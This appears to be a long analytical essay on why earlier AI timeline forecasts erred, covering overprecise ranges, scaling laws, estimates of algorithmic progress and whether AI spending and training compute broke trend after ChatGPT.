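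Cotra could have turned the disagreement between histories into a range, which the formula suggests would have been wide. With a K of 0.1, about the value for transistors, a 20-year forecast based on ten years of data has a 90% range that extends a factor of 19 in each direction. Forty years of data would reduce the factor to 8. But *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra had worked mostly on the compute requirement and given relatively little time to prices, algorithms and spending.

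### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Forecasters set most of these ranges by judgment rather than with a formula, and people's ranges tend to be too narrow even when they have good data. Psychologists call this overprecision, meaning too much confidence in the accuracy of one's estimates.

People's 90% ranges contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range that contains the true value 60% of the time is about half as wide as it should be, and one that contains it 30% of the time is about a quarter of the right width.

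Technology forecasts show the same tendency. Farmer and Lafond note that individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar power look narrow compared with Farmer and Lafond's own. For decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three. Several studies that Farmer and Lafond cite found that statistical ranges are also too narrow when the noise is estimated from how well a model fits past data instead of how well it forecasts data it was not fitted to.

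*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 16 questions with numerical answers. Half of the answers should have fallen in the middle 50% of the forecast, but only two did. Both were counts of research papers, which tend to follow a steady trend. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would do this badly about once in 480 tries. The two Metaculus forecasts that held, for training cost and compute, did better than this record would suggest.

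AI researchers did much better in a survey that Grace ran in 2016, in which 352 experts gave 90% ranges for when AI would reach various milestones. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they had been wrong only once, in expecting that AI would already beat people at the video game Angry Birds. So AI experts can give ranges that contain the outcome, at least for milestone dates, where they may feel freer to admit that they don't know.

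The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) is a survey that lets people check their own ranges. Carlini complained that people have very confident opinions about AI's future, and that five years earlier they would have been just as confident and completely wrong. The survey has about 30 questions. Half are yes-or-no questions that call for a probability, and the rest ask for a low and a high value that the respondent is 90% sure the answer will fall between. Respondents can choose to receive a reminder of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030, which makes it harder to misremember how sure they were.

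Combining forecasts can narrow a range further. The top of the XPT range is the median of the participants' own upper limits, so it doesn't depend on how high the highest ones were. If a third of the participants had expected costs in the hundreds of millions, the median upper limit could still have been $70 million. Averaging everyone's probabilities instead would have raised the upper limit into the hundreds of millions.

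### Forecasters against simple algorithms

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants with two simple algorithms on the questions whose outcomes were known. One predicted no change and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either. These results don't support the idea that forecasters' judgment added enough information to justify narrower ranges than a trend formula gives.

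Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend.

The choice of questions explains part of this result, as the Institute acknowledges. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. If a question asks whether a rare disaster will happen within two years, an algorithm that predicts no change gives it a probability of zero and gets a perfect score if nothing happens. A forecaster who says 2% scores slightly worse, even if 2% was the better estimate. The algorithms would have scored worse on a set of questions with more surprises.

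Training cost was one of the surprises. A forecast that it would stay at its $10 million plateau would have been too low by a factor of about 18. Extending a trend might have worked well or badly, depending on which trend the forecaster chose. Growth of 2.4× a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues later estimated for the period since 2016, takes $10 million in April 2022 to about $106 million by the end of 2024. A forecaster in 2022 did not have that estimate, which draws partly on later models. The trend from AlphaZero to PaLM was flat, so extending it would have given $10 million again.

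### How much wider the ranges needed to be

For each observed value above its range, the figures below show how many times wider the range would have had to be to include it. Each figure is the distance from the middle of the forecast to the observed value, divided by the distance from the middle to the top of the range, with both distances measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Observed value | Widening needed |
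|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run by end of 2024 (XPT superforecasters) | $89 million or $178 million, depending on the costing method | 1.3 or 2.3 times |
| Yearly growth in spending (Direct Approach) | 100% since GPT-4, or 140% since 2016 | 1.2 or 2.3 times |
| Yearly algorithmic gain (Direct Approach) | 10×, on Ho's estimate | 2.3 or 2.6 times, depending on the version of the range |
| Yearly growth in spending, 2024–2050 (XPT superforecasters) | 100% so far | 28 times |

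The first three misses are ordinary errors. Research on overprecision suggests that people's 90% ranges need to be two to four times as wide, and widening these ranges by a factor of 2.6 would have prevented all three. Under the lower estimates of cost and spending growth, a much smaller correction would have been enough. A forecaster who had allowed only for yearly shocks would have made a five-year range 1.5 times as wide by including the uncertainty in a trend based on four years of data.

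Spending growth may slow a great deal before 2050, but no plausible correction for a short history would make the long-run forecast's range 28 times wider. The range is narrow partly because Hadshar paired the low forecast for 2024 with the low one for 2050, and the high with the high. Growth from the low 2024 forecast of $10 million to the high 2050 forecast of about $1 billion would average 19% a year, which is well above the 11% at the top of the range but still far below recent growth.

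Wider ranges would not have moved the center of each forecast. The Direct Approach range would still have been centered below past growth, and the superforecasters' median cost would still have been a fifth of Metaculus's figure. Hadshar's run of Bio Anchors used the superforecasters' medians, so it would have produced the same late date.

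## How much capability a unit of compute buys

Cotra gave no ranges for the rates of algorithmic progress, so wider ranges could not have helped with this input. The rates were well below most later estimates for language models. A unit of compute may have begun to produce more capability than it used to, or Cotra may have taken the rates from a task that was a poor guide to language models. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how much capability forecasters expected from a unit of compute.

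### Scaling laws

According to the scaling hypothesis, an AI model's performance improves predictably as its size, training data and training compute grow together. Size means the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For language models, researchers count data in tokens (words or pieces of words) and measure performance by the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

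Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in size, data and compute. If a developer divides the compute well between size and data, the law for compute is:

loss = (constant / compute)^0.050

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a drop of 11%. This relation between compute and loss held over eight orders of magnitude, so developers could estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it.

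Kaplan and colleagues noted that the improvement must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so ten times as much compute is enough to train about 3.2 times as many parameters on 3.2 times as many tokens. The examples below use the exponents in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), α = 0.336 and β = 0.283.

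| Starting model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss with ten times the compute | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 27.4 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 2.28 | 10% |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.93 | 1.86 | 4% |

The small model's loss falls by close to Kaplan and colleagues' 11%. The large model's loss falls by a smaller percentage because the floor makes up most of it. The part above the floor falls by about 30% for both models.

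Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times more compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had trained mostly small models and used the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

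To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the new allocation cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

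Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is best only for minimizing loss with a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data because it is cheaper to run. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in ability even if their developers know the same techniques.

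### From loss to useful abilities

A forecaster can't tell from the loss when AI will be able to do a scientist's job, because the loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, many of which require no reasoning to predict. When the loss falls from 1.93 to 1.86, as in the table, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises only from 14.5% to 15.6%.

Small gains in accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps and any error ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will finish 37% of the time.

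A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better test score either. In 2026, Patel and Han trained small models using published methods from different years, as they describe in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. At their largest compute budget, the method from a model called NeoX produced lower benchmark scores than the older GPT-2 method, even though it had a lower loss on one set of held-out text. They suspect noise in the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and added to doubts about training ever-larger models, according to the news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

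Forecasters needed a way to estimate how much compute a given level of ability would require. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and with evolution, while Epoch AI used scaling laws in its Direct Approach model. In both models, more compute would keep producing better AI, and this part of the forecasts has held up well.

Cotra relied on Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much data a large model needs, assuming that data grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Under that assumption, a model 100 times larger would need 40 times more data. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule it would need 100 times more, which raises the compute requirement by a factor of 2.5. Correcting this alone would have made Cotra's forecast later, so this assumption can't explain why the forecast was too late.

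### Where Cotra's rate came from

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found for image classifiers. Cotra also considered software for a type of optimization problem, where solving time had halved every 13 months for 21 years, and a secondhand summary of a 2013 study by Grace, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

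Cotra then lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, because narrow benchmarks are easier to improve on and because a transformative model might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Cotra also capped the total gain from 2020 onward at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the comparison. Algorithms improving at 3× a year would reach the 100-fold cap in just over four years.

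Hernandez and Brown also gave reasons to adjust the rate upward. They found much faster progress in machine translation, the task in their study closest to language modeling. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, needed 61 times less compute than a translation system from three years earlier, which means the compute needed halved every six months. They also thought their image result probably understated progress on the most capable systems. Their method doesn't count reaching an ability for the first time, so the 44-fold gain excludes the advance made by AlexNet itself.

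The choice of halving time makes a large difference within a few years.

| Halving time | Basis | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Hernandez and Brown, translation | 4× | 1,024× |
| 8 months | Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8× | 181× |
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown, image classification | 1.7× | 13× |
| 24 months | Cotra's fastest rate | 1.4× | 5.7× |
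| 42 months | Cotra's slowest rate | 1.2× | 2.7× |

After five years, the gain at Ho and colleagues' rate is 32 times the gain at Cotra's fastest rate. Cotra lengthened the image result's halving time from 16 to 24 months, which accounts for a factor of 2.4. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from starting at 16 months instead of Ho and colleagues' 8. Most of the error therefore came from the image result rather than from Cotra's adjustment.

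*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error to the task used to measure progress. AlexNet's performance was impressive in 2012 but easy to match later, and researchers had already found the simple improvements. There was more room for improvement at the frontier of AI, so progress there was faster.

This explanation seems incomplete. Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement at a higher level of accuracy and got almost the same halving time, 17 months. Ho and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu later applied a statistical method to image classification and got nine months, close to the eight months for language. Much of the difference may therefore come from the measurement method. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest accuracy, whereas the statistical studies used models of many sizes, including the largest of their time.

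### Measuring progress in language models

Ho and colleagues estimated progress from published results, because retraining a decade of language models would be too expensive. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on standard collections of text, and fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective by a fixed percentage every year. If a 2023 model achieves a loss that would have required eight times as much compute with 2021 methods, the compute needed for that loss has halved three times in two years, or once every eight months.

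In the study's preferred model, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3× across the interval) and is the source of the commonly quoted figure of about 3×. The ten best-fitting models together give a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's 2026 collection of estimates still lists 3× a year for this study, but with an interval of 1.5× to 64× after an update to the data.

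Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues observed no gain that large between any two models in their data. Developers also increased training compute about a million-fold over the same period, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger models.

Another problem is that the formula uses the same algorithm quality for every developer in a given year. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

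Other researchers look for later models that match an earlier model's ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this using a common scale of ability built from many benchmarks. Its main statistical method estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 6× a year, an alternative gives 20×, and comparing models directly gives about 10×. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* fits lines through the most efficient models at each level of ability and gets 16× to 60× a year.

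A few unusual models can distort such comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. Ho treats results like this as obvious outliers, but they show how much the comparisons depend on which models happen to come out in a given month.

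Several estimates are close to 3×, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading. It lists Ho and colleagues' rate, a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 3× from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. It reaches 3× by considering only openly available models and dividing out the falling price of hardware. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so this result is weak evidence about training.

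### Gains that grow with scale

If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to identify the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by removing improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

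The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could account for only about a 76-fold gain.

The rest might come from improvements that matter more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But the improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

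Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's training compute in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Kaplan and colleagues' allocation to Hoffmann and colleagues' | 3.7× |
| Improvements whose effect does not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The new architecture and the new allocation account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain averages 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold.

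If this is right, measured algorithmic progress can continue without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share one design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow. The compute of notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, so the advantage over the LSTM must roughly double with each tenfold increase in compute.

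The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching 2023 levels means extrapolating the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Ho's February 2026 account of the work put the total above 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, and the difference in scale alone is unlikely to explain the gap between that figure and 3,360. Better tuning might also make the LSTM look more efficient. Ho and colleagues' statistical model estimates only a 6.6-fold gain from the Transformer at 10²² FLOP, with an interval of 3.2 to 28.2, compared with Gundlach and colleagues' 352.

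I would put more trust in the direction of this result than in its size.

 A separate study by Droppo and Elibol also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, in that case at modeling speech.

Scale may also explain Hernandez and Brown's slow rate. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that algorithmic efficiency in language models doubles about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training a classifier to AlexNet's accuracy takes less compute than that. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time may therefore have been about right for small training runs and wrong mainly for the largest ones.

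This undermines the way forecasting models combine their inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual formula, capability = A × T, with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Training compute is T and the quality of the algorithms is A. While T is smaller than A, capability equals T², so ten times more compute raises capability 100-fold. Someone using the usual formula would attribute the extra factor of ten to better algorithms, even though the algorithms hadn't changed. A forecaster who underestimates compute will then also underestimate algorithmic progress, and a simulation that draws the two independently will understate how often both are high.

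*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that growth in compute may also have led researchers to develop algorithms suited to large scale. With less compute, researchers might have found more improvements that work at small scale.

### Better data

Some of the gain in capability per unit of compute comes from better training data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages, but they now select text carefully and generate some of it with other models. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the gain, although changes to architecture and training methods had recently begun to contribute more.

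Patel and Han tested this by combining training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year. The savings overlap, since independent savings would have multiplied to a factor of 44.

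The rate of 1.57× a year is close to Cotra's fastest rate of 1.4×, but it doesn't show that Cotra's forecast was right. Patel and Han's runs were tiny by current standards and left out synthetic data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text. Many improvements to methods were valuable because they kept very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

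### Compute spent on answering

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a correct answer. This is part of post-training, the training that follows the initial stage of learning to predict text.

Training compute doesn't include the compute used to run a model, which is about two FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters uses 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 500-token answer and 1.4 × 10¹⁵ to write a 10,000-token one. On many problems the longer answer is more likely to be correct, though each further improvement requires multiplying the number of tokens again.

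The older forecasting models had no input for paying more to get a better answer from the same model. The Direct Approach model has four adjustable components: investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. A user could represent reasoning models only by raising algorithmic progress or lowering the compute requirement, and neither change would let them vary the spending on each answer.

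Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the one from the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone.

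Progress on benchmarks also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tries to correct for this by interpolating between record-setting models. Points on the index also can't be converted into compute in any simple way.

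### A regime change or a poor proxy

The evidence suggests that the rate in Bio Anchors was already wrong when Cotra wrote it. To check whether algorithmic progress had sped up, Ho and colleagues compared the rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the comparison for 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and a speedup then would have come three years before Cotra wrote. Their data were too noisy to rule out smaller changes in other years. The paper that Cotra used also included the fast translation results.

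Cotra could not have known in 2020 how strongly the gains depend on scale, because the experiments came later. But that dependence is not a regime change either. The Transformer's advantage may have grown with compute in the same way throughout, and a small-scale measurement would have missed it at any time. The XPT question on algorithmic progress had the same weakness, because it was also about image classification.

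Reasoning models are a better candidate for a real change, since they appeared after these forecasts and gave developers a new way to use compute. But their initial effect was too small to explain much of the error in Bio Anchors. At the 1.2 orders of magnitude a year in the first worked example, a tenfold gain equals about ten months of growth in effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* likewise concludes that reasoning models were probably not a major cause of the error. A lasting increase in the pace of progress would matter much more, but there are only about two years of data on it.

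The case for a regime change is stronger for the Direct Approach model, whose range contains 3× a year but not 10×. The 3× estimate covers only pre-training, while the 10× estimate includes post-training. Some of the difference may reflect real acceleration since 2023, but some estimates that mostly exclude post-training are also well above 3×, so the original range may have been too low.

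## The rise in AI spending after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the XPT had closed. Companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI hardware. People often defend the forecasters by arguing that ChatGPT changed the spending trend, so even a long and accurate record of past spending would have misled them.

That defense holds for some data series but not others. Total spending by the big data-center owners started growing much faster, and additions of AI computing capacity jumped in 2023. But the compute used in the largest training runs, which is much closer to the quantity the forecasters were predicting, kept growing at about its old rate.

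### How to detect a break

A structural break is a date after which a different trend fits a series. To look for one, a statistician fits a single trend to the logarithm of the series, then fits two trends with a break between them, trying every possible date for the break and keeping the best. Two trends always fit at least as well as one because they have more numbers to adjust, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. One common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

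BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of values the model estimates, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability the fitted model gives to the data. A lower BIC is better. With 333 data points, ln(n) is 5.8, so an extra value is worth including only if it raises ln(L) by more than 2.9.

A series can break from its trend by jumping to a higher level and then growing at its old rate, or by starting to grow faster. Suppose spending has been growing 20% a year. It could double at once and then return to 20% growth, or its growth rate could rise to 70% and stay there. The table shows spending in each case as a multiple of the old trend.

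| Years after the break | One-time doubling | Growth of 70% instead of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

A one-time jump in spending and a lasting change in its growth rate look much the same after two years, but they call for different corrections. After a one-time jump, a forecaster can keep the old growth rate and start from the new level. If the growth rate has changed, the error from using the old one gets larger every year.

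Some analyses assume a break in the spending trend instead of testing for one. To estimate AI's share of US spending on computers, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in that spending as a share of GDP and attributed all growth above it to AI. This measures how far spending has departed from the earlier trend, but the date of the break and its cause are assumptions.

### Capital spending by the cloud companies

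Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which analysts call hyperscalers, own many of the world's largest data centers. Their capital expenditure (capex) is what they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

| Year | Combined capex, $ billions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 160 | |
| 2023 | 155 | −3% |
| 2024 | 240 | +55% |
| 2025 | 410 | +71% |
| 2026 | 800, partly forecast | +95% |

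The figures up to 2024 are rounded totals of the cash purchases of property and equipment in the companies' filings. The 2025 figure is calculated from a consensus estimate, reported by the Miami Herald in May 2026, that capex would rise 83% to $755 billion in 2026. The Barron's article *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) gives $330 billion for the first half of 2026 and an expected $469 billion for the second.

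Other counts differ because they cover different companies or include leases. According to CIO Dive, Synergy Research Group counted $142 billion for the third quarter of 2025, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) has $106 billion for the same quarter, up 75%, which is closer to the growth in the table.

Flat spending in 2023 makes the break look sharper than it was. Amazon cut its capex by about $11 billion that year, largely by building fewer warehouses, which offset an increase at the other companies. Spending had also grown quickly before then. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* describes an earlier cloud boom, then a lull, then AI spending. The five companies' capex roughly quadrupled from 2016 to 2021, or about 32% a year. If that trend had continued, it would have reached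 just under $400 billion in 2025, close to the actual figure.

So in 2025 capex had only caught up with its trend from before the lull, and it didn't rise far above that trend until 2026. But it was growing much faster than before. In Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which includes new finance leases, capex grows about 70% a year, more than twice the earlier rate of 32%. The analysis fits one trend to data starting with GPT-4's release, so it doesn't test for a break. Even so, three years of growth at 55% or more are hard to explain as a continuation of the earlier rate.

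### Additions of computing capacity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since, according to Epoch AI. This looks more like a one-time jump in sales than a lasting increase in their growth rate. If 2.5× a year is the normal rate, the 2023 surge left sales of computing power about 2.4 times higher than they would otherwise have been.

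Nvidia's reported data-center revenue followed the same pattern. Epoch AI lists it at $15.0 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2023, $47.5 billion for the next and $115.3 billion for the one after, so it grew 3.2-fold and then 2.4-fold. Growth in Nvidia's AI sales later settled at about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Since a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year, 70% more spending buys about 2.5 times as much computing power, which matches the recent growth in capacity.

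It is less certain that 2.5× was also normal before 2023. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 2.3× a year for the total stock of computing power in Nvidia chips, which provides some support. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and might only reflect a pause between chip generations.

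### The compute in training runs

Epoch AI tested for a break in the training compute trend, using 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counted as notable if, for example, it was highly cited or set a record on a recognized benchmark. A single trend of 4.1× a year had the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. Allowing the growth rate to change at some date raised the BIC by 6 points, and allowing a jump raised it by 9.

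This result is not very firm. When the researchers resampled the models 1,000 times, a change in growth was preferred in 42% of the samples and a jump in 46%. A chi-squared test, which penalizes flexibility less, favored both kinds of break in the full data. The most recent period also had few models. Estimated growth since February 2022 was 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×, wide enough to allow a large change in either direction.

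The test result was clearer for models that were among the ten largest when they came out. A single trend fitted these models badly, but the break was a slowdown in about 2018, when growth fell to 4.2× a year. Growth in the largest language models also slowed, to 5.0× a year from around mid-2020, after they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

When the researchers allowed a jump in the series for all notable language models, the best date for it was November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The match is probably a coincidence. The interval for the date runs from January 2018 to November 2023, and the estimated growth afterward ranges from 4× to nearly 10,000× a year. The BIC was also 12 points worse than for a single trend.

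These data end 18 months after ChatGPT's release, so later models are a better test of whether training compute grew faster after it. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, an increase of 4.5× a year between their release dates. ChatGPT didn't affect that rate, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training compute grew 4.0× a year, which is no faster.

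This comparison depends heavily on the rough estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 used half as much compute as estimated, growth sped up from 3.5× to 5.3× a year, and if it used twice as much, growth slowed from 5.7× to 2.9×. But the longer trend doesn't depend on any one model, and Epoch AI still puts it at 5× a year since 2020. Not every company kept up with that rate. Transformer points out that earlier GPT releases were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 ended this pattern.

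Growth in the cost of the largest training runs has not sped up either. It has been about 2.0× a year since GPT-4, compared with Cottier and colleagues' figure of 2.4× a year since 2016.

### From users to chips

Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told CIO Dive that capex and capacity additions had both "ballooned" since ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100 chip all reached the market within about a year, so we can't tell from timing alone which of them caused the surge in capex. The case that ChatGPT caused it is stronger if we can trace money from its users to the companies that buy chips.

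Customer demand helps explain the rise in AI spending. ChatGPT and its competitors attracted hundreds of millions of users, many of whom paid. Epoch AI found that after each company reached $1 billion in annualized revenue, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.4× a year and Anthropic's 10×. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127% from a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

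Much of that revenue goes to compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's filing for a stock-market listing that it had also committed to buy $895.4 billion of compute. Spending on short-term compute helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss in the third.

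Revenue from AI models can't explain how the surge in spending began. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $9.3 billion on cloud computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which is about 4% of that year's hyperscaler capex. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill of $6.8 billion was still larger than its revenue of $4.5 billion. The hyperscalers paid for the early construction with profits from their older businesses because they expected future demand. Forecasts and demonstrations of AI may have encouraged that expectation.

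The five companies can't fund this growth from operating cash flow indefinitely. Epoch AI found that their capex was growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings to increase it further. Poleg also finds that their capex has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021.

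Competition between AI companies raised spending further. Meta offered researchers very large pay packages in 2025 and promised its new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, although xAI is a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs* article suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting chips in 2026.

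The supply of chips limited how quickly this money could turn into computing power. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so much of the capex in 2024 and 2025 reflects earlier decisions. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record capex was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Without these limits, spending might have risen faster and the break might have looked more like a jump.

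### Training and serving

One input to the forecasting models is how much a developer will spend on training a single model. Capex also pays for serving (running finished models for users) and much else. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

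According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving models and research in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Research includes training, but most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

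These shares give a rough upper limit for the cost of OpenAI's final training runs. The company spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If half of that went to research, and experiments again took most of the research budget, the final runs together cost less than about $4 billion. The record for a single run, about $400 million, is a thousandth of the hyperscalers' capex in 2025.

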